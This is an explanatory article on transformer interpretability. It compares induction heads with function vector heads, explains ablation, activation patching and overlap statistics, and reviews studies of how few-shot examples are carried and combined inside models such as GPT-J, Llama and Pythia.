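# Function vector heads and retrieval heads across language model families

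## Attention heads, induction heads and how a head's role is tested

Function vector heads and retrieval heads are two kinds of attention head, the component of a transformer language model that moves information from one place in a text to another. A function vector head carries a compact representation of a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt, such as translating English words into French. A retrieval head copies a needed fact out of a long text. Researchers have reported both kinds in many open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download), including Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Pythia, OLMo and Gemma. They give a head one of these names when it scores high on a particular test, but different groups have used different tests, tasks and models, so the same name may not always refer to the same kind of head. Much of the vocabulary and most of the methods come from earlier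 work on another type, the induction head.

### How a head reads and writes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of that token. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote.

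A head's work has two parts, and they use separate weights. To decide where to attend from position *i*, the head multiplies the stream at *i* by a query matrix and the stream at each position *j* up to *i* by a key matrix. The dot products of the results, after a normalising step, become shares of attention that add up to one. Call these shares *A*. The head then takes a weighted mix of what it finds at those positions and writes it at *i*:

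$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here *x* is the residual stream. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices (*V* and *O*) form the OV circuit, which determines what the head extracts from there and the form in which it writes it. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study the two circuits separately, for instance by recording the attention shares in one run, freezing them, and then examining only what the head writes.

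Two heads can have the same attention pattern but affect the output differently. For example, both could attend equally to the word "cold" at the same step, while one raises the logit of "cold" and the other raises the logit of "froid". Some tests for head types measure only attention and others measure only the effect on the output, so they may disagree.

### The induction head

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A was immediately followed by token B and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a story, the head attends to "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again.

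One head cannot do this alone, because it has to attend to a token based on what came before that token. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a small two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. In the early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Dursley" then also records that "Mrs" preceded it. In the later layer, the induction head's QK circuit compares the current token, "Mrs", with this shifted information and finds the match at "Dursley". Its OV circuit copies "Dursley" to the output. Induction heads do not form in one-layer models, because there is no earlier head to do the shifting.

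*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that the definition also works for large models, where tracing the weights is much harder. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that a head cannot succeed by relying on which words tend to occur together. The definition does not specify a mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism for the same behaviour, in which an earlier head passes along the *position* of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the token after it.

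The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures only the attention half of an induction head's behavior. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) computes it on an input of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each position in the repeat, it measures the share of attention that the head gives to the token right after the earlier copy of the current token. It averages these shares across the repeat, then across 1,000 random sequences.

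For example, a four-token sequence repeated once could be "lamp seven ox blue lamp seven ox blue". At each repeated token, the target is the token that followed its first occurrence. A head might give 0.9 of its attention to the original "seven" at the repeated "lamp", 0.8 to the original "ox" at the repeated "seven", 0.7 to the original "blue" at the repeated "ox", and 0.4 to the repeated "lamp" at the final "blue". Its score would be (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7. On the full 50-token version, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score about 0.014.

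This score has variants. Olsson and colleagues used a block of 25 random tokens four times in a row and averaged the score across ten sequences. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, took the 50-token length from TransformerLens, a widely used software library, and shortened it for models with a small context. They separately tested what the head writes by comparing its direct effect on the target token's logit with its direct effect on the logits of the other tokens in the sequence. This test misses any effect the head has through later layers.

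A head can score high on prefix matching, one half of the definition, and much lower on copying, the other half. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies repeated text word for word, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89 (the copying scale runs from −1 to 1). Another head in the same model had a higher prefix-matching score, 0.85, but a copying score of only 0.20. On parallel sentences in English, French and German, it attended to the words whose translations came next. Their larger models also contained a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. A list of heads chosen by induction score alone would include all of these.

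### What Olsson and colleagues claimed

The 2022 paper is best known for the hypothesis that induction heads, or heads using a looser version of the same matching, might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning here means any improvement in prediction that comes from having read more of the text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

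Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 natural-log units (nats) during a short window early in training, when induction heads also appeared. A gap of 0.4 nats means the right token gets about one and a half times the probability. They then altered the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with the previous one, which lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models with this change showed the improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack.

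The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the model. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement, which is strong causal evidence. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their full-scale models, for which they had only 14 or 15 training snapshots and mostly correlational evidence. They also noted that the early window might instead be when a model learns to chain heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result.

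The 2022 measure of in-context learning may not capture few-shot learning, which is what the term more often means. In few-shot learning, a model performs a task from a handful of input-output examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Yin and Steinhardt found that the measure and few-shot accuracy do not always change together, so they renamed the measure "token-loss difference".

### Removing and replacing a head's output

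Ablation means removing a head's contribution and seeing what the model loses. One way is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. Another is mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into an average and a variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

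Zero ablation and mean ablation each have a weakness. Setting a head's output to exactly zero gives later layers an input they did not receive in training, so the model may do worse for reasons unrelated to the information the head carried. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore favours resample ablation, which substitutes the head's output on some other real input. Mean ablation keeps the model nearer to normal operation but leaves in place whatever is constant across the reference prompts. If a head carries a task and every reference prompt shows that task, the average still contains it, and the ablation removes very little of interest. Yin and Steinhardt took their average across a dataset of many tasks, and report that their findings held up under other ablation methods. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation barely separated one group of heads from another in pilot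 runs.

Activation patching is more selective. It copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves one component's output, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with that saved output patched in, and checks how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test separates the component's effect on landmark information from its role in handling English, grammar or the fact that the sentence is about a place.

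The direction of copying determines what the test shows. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into an intact run tests whether the original was *necessary*. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both, though restoring either would repair a corrupted run. If the job needs both heads, restoring one does nothing, so the sufficiency test misses them. Real models contain backup heads that become active when the usual head is removed. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensation can make up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a head did nothing.

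### Why random heads are the yardstick

A drop in performance after removing a head is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of removing other heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, made this comparison in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The prompts listed four common words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads whose removal hurt performance most on half of the prompts and measured their effect on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the chosen five.

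The effect is real, but it does not show that these heads perform induction. Although the task is the induction pattern itself, three of the five heads cannot be induction heads, because they are in the model's first layer and no earlier head could have moved information for them. The damage was also not clearly specific to copying. Huang compared it with the damage to simple arithmetic, and in a larger rerun the extra harm to copying was no greater than ablating random heads could produce (p = 0.274). Ablation finds the heads that a task depends on, and some of those may do general processing that many tasks need.

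The measure of damage can also mislead. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic right, so its accuracy could not fall, but the log-probability of the right answer still changed. Many programs also zero a head incorrectly, by blanking a slice of the layer's output after the output matrix has mixed all the heads together. On Huang's task, the top five heads found this way included none of the correct top five.

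Random control heads should resemble the chosen heads in any property that might affect the result, apart from the role under test. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, replaced each chosen head with a random one from the same layer and, in a stricter version, with one that also gave a similar amount of attention to the image. The number of random sets also matters, because the smallest possible p-value is about 0.05 with 20 sets and 0.004 with 250.

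### When two lists of heads overlap

Much of the evidence about head types is a count of the heads that two lists share, such as the top heads on two different tests. Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B each have 1,024 heads. Two lists of 32 heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share one head on average (32 × 32 / 1,024), and would share four or more only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

This baseline assumes that every head is equally likely to appear on either list, which is rarely true. If both kinds of head occur only in the same half of the layers, the pool shrinks to 512 and the expected overlap doubles to two. A fair comparison therefore uses random lists with the same number of heads from each layer as the real lists.

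The overlap between two lists of heads is usually reported as Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 32 share one head, the overlap is 1/63, or 0.016. If they share sixteen, half of each list, it is 16/48, or 0.33. Yin and Steinhardt instead reported shared heads as a percentage of one list, which would be 50 per cent for the same sixteen heads, so figures from papers that use different measures need converting before they can be compared.

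### Families, lineages and head numbers

A model family is one developer's series of models. A lineage is one base model and all the models trained further from it, such as a chat version. The Pythia models, from 70 million parameters upwards, are one family, but each size had its own training run and so starts its own lineage.

Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, as in "layer 14, head 7". The head number is arbitrary because a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that reordering a layer's heads leaves its output unchanged, provided each head's four matrices move together. Which head takes on which role depends on the random starting weights and the course of training. Further training starts from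 the base model's weights, so head 7 in the resulting model is still the natural counterpart of head 7 in the same layer of the base model, though its role may drift. Head numbers do not correspond in this way between models trained from separate random starting weights.

Li and Shen look for corresponding heads in two separately trained models by rotating one model's residual stream to line up with the other's, then comparing the heads' QK and OV circuits. They compare whole circuits because the individual matrices are not unique. For example, one can change the query matrix and undo the change in the key matrix without affecting attention. The method pairs the models layer by layer and head by head, so it needs two models of the same shape. Models from different developers usually differ in depth or in heads per layer. For these, researchers have to run the same test on each model instead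 and compare how many heads pass, how deep in the model they are, and what removing them does.

Grouped-query attention complicates counting heads because several heads share the same keys and values. With 32 heads and eight sets of keys and values, each set serves four heads, which have separate query and output matrices. Those four may score alike because of the keys and values they share, so testing all 32 heads gives fewer than 32 independent results.

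## Function vector heads: heads that carry the task shown in the examples

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late", although no word in the prompt names the task. To produce that answer, the model has to get information about the task to the position of the last token. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used activation patching to look for the attention heads that carry it there. Unlike the induction score, this method measures how a head's output affects the answer.

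They began with a cruder experiment on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. They gave it many prompts with examples of antonyms and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then gave the model a single word with no examples and added this average to the stream at the same layer. GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The stream therefore carries some information about the task, but it also carries everything else that the heads and MLPs have written up to that layer. The FV score is used to find which heads wrote the task information.

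### The FV score

The procedure starts from ordinary few-shot prompts, each with ten input-output examples of one task followed by a new input. Todd and colleagues used 100 of these per task and kept only prompts on which the model ranked the right answer first. For each head they recorded the output at the last token and averaged it over the prompts. For head *j* in layer *ℓ* and task *t*, with *P* the set of prompts, the average is:

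$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts differ in their examples and final input, so the parts of the head's output that are specific to a particular word mostly average out. The average keeps what all the prompts share, which includes the task but also incidental features such as the question-and-answer layout.

A second set of prompts deals with the layout. Here each input comes with a randomly chosen output, so "hot" might go with "short". The layout and the kind of words stay the same, but the examples no longer show a consistent rule. Todd and colleagues ran the model on 25 of these shuffled prompts per task, each time replacing one head's output at the last token with that head's average from the intact prompts. The resulting change in the probability of the right answer *y* is the head's causal indirect effect on that prompt:

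$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here *f(p)[y]* is the probability that the model gives to *y* after prompt *p*, and the tilde marks a shuffled prompt. The FV score is the average of this effect over the shuffled prompts of each task and then over tasks (*T* is the set of tasks). Todd and colleagues call it the average indirect effect:

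$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

The function vector heads are the ones at the top of the ranking.

In an example with invented numbers, a shuffled antonym prompt ends in "early", and the model gives "late" a probability of 0.10. Patching in one head's average raises the probability to 0.16, an effect of 0.06. The effects on two more shuffled antonym prompts are 0.05 and 0.01, so the head's average effect for antonyms is 0.04. If the same head's average effect is 0.07 on country capitals and 0.01 on past tenses, its FV score over the three tasks is (0.04 + 0.07 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.04.

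The best head in GPT-J scored about 0.053, which means that on its own it raised the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points on average. The best heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B scored about 0.047 and 0.037. Scoring every head also takes a lot of compute. Todd and colleagues scored GPT-J's 448 heads on 18 tasks, with 25 shuffled prompts per task, which comes to about 200,000 patched runs. They used only tasks on which the model, given ten examples, did better than it would by always giving the most common answer.

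The score tests whether a head is sufficient, so a high score does not show that the model needs the head, and a head that works only in combination with others can score low. Averaging over tasks also favours heads that help on many tasks. A head that added 0.18 on one task and nothing on the other 17 would score just 0.01. The averaging may not matter much in GPT-J, because Todd and colleagues found that largely the same heads had the bigger effects across tasks.

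### From a list of heads to a function vector

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the chosen heads, where *A* is the set of those heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in A} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues added the function vector, the combined average output of the chosen heads, to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the model. That was layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model) and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The chosen heads sit in different layers, and in GPT-J, adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about as well as adding the combined output at a single layer.

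They tested the vector on prompts with shuffled labels and on zero-shot prompts, which contain only the new input. The accuracies below are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + function vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
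| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when it saw ten intact examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J is therefore the share of its few-shot successes that the vector recovers, and its accuracy on all queries would be lower where few-shot prompting fails. The filter does not seem to inflate the results much, since without it GPT-J's results fell slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed about the same.

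Zero-shot prompts are the harder test, because a shuffled prompt still shows the layout and the kind of answer wanted. GPT-J gets 39.1% right from that alone. Adding the average of the whole residual stream, as in the first experiment, gave 79.5% accuracy on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. Selecting the heads made a larger difference on zero-shot prompts, which gave the model no other help.

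On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The vector also works in prompts unlike those it came from. Across 20 other prompt layouts, it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. In a sentence such as *The word "x", means*, GPT-J produced the antonym 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector, up from 1.5% without it.

A function vector seems to do more than make a class of words, such as the names of capital cities, more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-capital vector directly into scores for tokens, the top five were all capitals. But when they constructed other vectors that gave the same 100 top tokens nearly the same probabilities, these did much worse. They scored 4.8% on antonyms, against 48.2% for the real vector, and 58.1% on capitals, against 83.2%.

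A single function vector produces antonyms in both directions, such as "small" from "big" and "big" from "small". Simple addition can't explain this, because if adding a fixed vector *v* to the representation of each word gave the other, 2*v* would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore be doing something more than adding the vector to the word. The vector seems to trigger a computation in the layers above it, which is consistent with it having almost no effect when added in the last third or so of the layers.

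Most of these tasks map one word to another, and the method does less well on harder ones. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors from eight-example prompts in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models. On converting text to upper case, all four models scored 100% with examples and between 50.8% and 98.4% with the vectors alone. On reversing a sequence, they scored 21.9% to 67.2% with examples and 0% to 21.1% with the vectors alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.9% with no examples, 41.7% with the vector and 80.1% with examples. The method also failed completely in one case on an easy task, translation, where Qwen3 4B scored 0% with the vector and 69.5% with examples.

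Results from Xiong and colleagues' method suggest why sequence tasks are harder. The method records how the examples change attention outputs at every position, including the words of the query and the tokens of the answer as the model generates them, then replays those changes without the examples. In Qwen3 4B, limiting the replay to the fixed words of the prompt template made no difference to translation (67.2% either way) but cut reversal from 39.1% to 7.8%. The FV score is measured at only one position, the last token before the answer, so it would miss heads that help with a longer task by acting elsewhere in the prompt or later in the answer.

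### How many heads to count

Every head has an FV score, so identifying the function vector heads requires a cutoff. Todd and colleagues tested different numbers of heads in GPT-J and found that for most tasks the vector's zero-shot accuracy began to level off at around ten, although some tasks kept improving with more. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads.

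| Model | Heads in the model | Heads chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The usual cut-off of about 2% is a convention based on where a curve flattened in one model. The share of heads that carry the task may be different in other models.

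Other researchers have used different cutoffs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, used the same kind of scoring on six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and kept between 20 and 70 heads in each. The share of heads kept ranged from 3.0% in Gemma 2 9B to 9.6% in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B has only 208 heads, so a 2% cutoff would have kept four instead of 20. A head could easily count as a "function vector head" in one paper and not in another, even if both gave it the same score.

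The choice of ranking is also open to question. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, ranked heads without shuffled prompts. They measured how much attention each head gives, on average over a large body of text, from one type of token to another. They used these averages to predict the head's output on a new prompt from the tokens it contains, ignoring their order. Any difference between the actual and predicted output must come from something specific to the context. They selected the heads with the largest differences on a task's prompts and used those differences as the function vector. Tasks transferred about as accurately as with heads chosen by patching, and selecting the heads took one forward pass (one run of the model) instead of many thousands.

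If two different rankings of heads both produce a working function vector, its working cannot show that either ranking has found *the* heads responsible. Two rather different lists of heads can also give similar accuracy.

### Task vectors, which pick out no heads

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reported a vector closely related to the function vector. In their example, the task is to name the colour of a fruit or vegetable. They first run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the whole residual stream at the last arrow after some middle layer. "Plum" is a dummy query, used so that the real query doesn't affect the saved vector. They then run the model on only "Corn →" and replace the residual stream at its arrow, in the same layer, with the saved vector. If that vector contains the rule, the model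 should answer "Yellow".

Across 18 tasks and seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia series, patching in the vector kept about 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy. With no examples and no patch, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The vector can also override examples in the prompt. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense but the patched vector came from a task that changed them to the "-ing" form, LLaMA 7B produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

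These results look much better than the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues got in GPT-J by averaging the whole stream, but the procedures differ. Hendel and colleagues replaced the stream at the layer that worked best for each model on separate data. Todd and colleagues added their average to the existing stream at a fixed layer.

Task vectors are good evidence that models form a compact representation of the task. Because a task vector is the whole residual stream, it shows the depth and position at which the model holds the task, but not which heads put it there or whether a small set of heads is responsible.

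### Where the heads attend

At the last token of a few-shot prompt, the top ten heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, such as "cold" and "short" in "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". An induction head could produce the same pattern, because both words follow earlier colons and the prompt ends with a colon. However, only three of the ten heads also had relatively high induction scores.

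The word "cold" helps identify the task because it follows "hot". On its own, it could equally be the answer in a translation exercise or part of a list of adjectives. Earlier layers must therefore have already added information about the pair to the residual stream at "cold". The function vector heads can then collect this information from each example and combine it at the last token.

### How the examples add up

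Wang and colleagues tested how that combination works. Todd and colleagues had averaged over many prompts, which hides the contribution of any one example. Wang and colleagues instead computed a function vector for each single prompt, by summing the outputs of the function vector heads at its last token. They then found what each example contributes by blocking attention, so that the last token could attend only to example *i* and the query. The heads' summed output under this restriction is a per-example vector, *vᵢ*. The hypothesis is that the full vector for a prompt with *n* examples is close to a weighted sum of these:

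$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had already made the similar conjecture that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples in the prompt.

Some of this additivity follows from how attention works. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions. If its queries and keys stayed fixed, and it attended only to the examples, its full output would be exactly the sum of its outputs on each example alone, weighted by each example's share of attention. But the queries change, because blocking the other examples also changes the last token's representation in later layers. Different heads may also divide their attention differently. Wang and colleagues made the test stricter by fitting one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so the weight on the second example, for instance, had to be the same in every prompt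 and for all the heads together.

In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sums pointed in nearly the same direction as the real function vectors (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 is identical) and accounted for most of their variation (average R² of at least 0.875). When Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed vectors to zero-shot prompts, the model reached most of the accuracy it had with the real ones. The fits were looser in a smaller check with 20 examples, on two tasks in two Gemma models, where cosine similarities ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. The reconstructed vectors still produced 82% to 112% of the accuracy that the real vectors did.

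Wang and colleagues compared these numbers with two baselines. Randomly rearranging the dimensions of the per-example vectors and flipping their signs reduced the fit to almost nothing. Pairing each prompt with per-example vectors from other prompts for the same task reduced it far less, with cosine similarity often still at 0.80 to 0.85. Much of the good fit therefore reflects a direction that all examples of a task share. The particular examples in the prompt account for the remaining improvement, which is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

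The weights show which examples matter most, and they depend on whether tokens in later examples can attend to earlier ones, as they normally do. Wang and colleagues blocked this attention but left attention within each example and from the last token intact. On five-example country-capital prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the weights then rose steadily from 0.16 for the first example to 0.31 for the last. With normal attention, the second example had the largest weight, 0.36, and the last had 0.18.

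The effect is stronger when some examples are ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let: let" fits both the rule and simple copying, while "make: made" is clear because it rules out copying. With the clear examples in second and fourth place, the five weights under normal attention were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01. The function vector heads also attended more to the clear examples under normal attention. In ten-example prompts with three clear examples, those three received 61% of the heads' attention to examples, compared with 32%, close to an even split, when the examples could not attend to one another.

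This change could improve the function vector by two routes. Earlier examples might alter where the heads attend (the QK circuit), or they might alter the content that the heads pick up once they attend there (the values, which feed the OV circuit). Wang and colleagues separated the two by recording queries, keys and values in both conditions and recombining them. *F(1,0)*, for instance, is the best zero-shot accuracy they could get from a function vector built with normal queries and keys but with values from the blocked condition. The contribution of the QK route is its average benefit over the two settings of the values:

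$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The formula for the values' contribution is the same with the roles swapped. Suppose accuracy were 0.40 with neither normal queries and keys nor normal values, 0.60 with only normal queries and keys, 0.45 with only normal values, and 0.70 with both. The QK route would then contribute 0.225 of the 0.30 gain, and the values would contribute 0.075.

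Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on all six models, with three prompt lengths. On ambiguous tasks, the QK route contributed at least five percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, prompt length, example order and task. The value route did so in 56, including only three where the QK route did not. On unambiguous tasks, neither route reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations, so letting information pass between examples often made little difference. When it does help, it does so mainly by directing the heads to the more informative examples.

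The heads' selectivity seems to depend on rather loose cues. In an exploratory test on Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues took the last token's queries from prompts whose examples did not follow the task's rule and patched them into normal prompts. In many cases, queries from prompts that paired each input with itself, or each output with itself, produced attention patterns and accuracies within a few points of the originals. Examples with the right kind of words were often enough to direct the heads' attention to the informative positions, even when those examples showed the wrong rule.

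## How function vector heads differ from induction heads

Function vector (FV) heads and induction heads can look alike on a few-shot prompt. Both attend from the last token to the example outputs, and three of the ten FV heads in GPT-J also had fairly high induction scores. An FV head might therefore just be an induction head identified by a different test. To check this, Yin and Steinhardt scored every head on both measures in 12 models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion), and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 few-shot tasks to compute FV scores and another 19 to measure how much accuracy a model loses without particular heads.

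### Different heads with related scores

Yin and Steinhardt classified the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads and the 2% with the highest FV scores as FV heads. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the 12 models. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the induction heads were also FV heads. But in most models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were at a similar percentile for FV score, whereas random heads would average around the 50th.

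Both results can be true because 2% is a narrow cutoff. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each list contains 20. A head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks between about 51st and 102nd, which is well above a typical head but outside the top 20. If all 20 FV heads had induction scores in that range, the two lists would not overlap, even though the two scores tend to rise together.

Zero overlap also doesn't show that the two roles exclude each other, since two random lists of 20 heads out of 1,024 would have no heads in common about two-thirds of the time. They would share three heads (15%) less than 1% of the time. Four of the 12 models have fewer than 150 heads, so each of their lists contains at most three heads, and a single shared head would give an overlap of at least 33%. Those four must therefore be among the seven models with no overlap, which is what chance would usually produce. The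 amount of overlap also depends on the cutoff, as Yin and Steinhardt found more when they took more heads from each ranking.

The percentiles are only ranks, and most heads score low on both tests, so a head can be at the 90th percentile for induction without doing much of it. Induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper, but the ranges overlap, so position in the model doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds either.

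### Removing one kind and keeping the other

Because FV and induction scores are correlated, ordinary ablation gives ambiguous results. Suppose a researcher removes the top 10% of heads by induction score from a model with 1,024 heads. A typical FV head ranks high enough on induction to be among the 102 removed. If few-shot accuracy then falls, the cause could be the loss of induction heads or the loss of FV heads.

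Yin and Steinhardt's solution was ablation with exclusion. To ablate induction heads, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any in the top 2% by FV score. To ablate FV heads, they removed the heads with the highest FV scores, skipping any in the top 2% by induction score. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads this way and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

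When Yin and Steinhardt included heads that were on both lists, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads but less than removing FV heads. The difference between induction and FV heads shrank as they removed more heads and the lists overlapped more. When they excluded the shared heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap was wider in larger models. They concluded that the effect earlier studies attributed to induction heads came from those that also had high FV scores.

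In the 70-million-parameter model, function vector heads and induction heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute this to scale, which is plausible because the gap kept growing with model size. But this model has only 48 heads, so excluding the top 2% leaves out only one head.

The result with exclusion shows that a larger model can lose many induction heads and keep most of its few-shot accuracy, provided its top FV heads remain. It doesn't show that induction is unimportant for few-shot learning. Any head in the top 2% on both scores stays in place in both versions of the experiment, so neither version can show which of that head's two behaviours matters.

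The comparison also favours FV heads to some extent, because their ranking comes from few-shot prompts, while the induction ranking comes from random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and evaluation prevents the FV ranking from being tailored to the evaluation tasks, but a ranking based on few-shot answers should still be better at finding heads that matter for few-shot answers.

Another reason not to read too much into a small effect from removing induction heads is that the heads with the clearest induction behaviour may not do all of the induction. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five such heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's improvement on the second copy of a random sequence. Removing them together with other heads that did almost nothing individually eliminated virtually all of the improvement. Yin and Steinhardt's larger ablations probably included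 many of these weaker heads, but their smaller ones may not have.

Heads in a group can also work against one another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models, selecting heads that were sensitive to the labels in the examples, a looser criterion than the FV score. The models had to label pairs of numbers A or B according to a hidden rule. Some heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. On one family of rules in Pythia 410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it. Induction heads could cancel out in the same way, since Olsson and colleagues found some with high prefix-matching scores that lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

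### The opposite result for token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations and measured their effect on token-loss difference, Olsson and colleagues' measure of how far the loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token. They averaged it over 10,000 passages of ordinary text. In the smallest models, removing either FV heads or induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger.

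This explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 work. Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to a measure that does depend on those heads, but later researchers took the result to be about few-shot learning.

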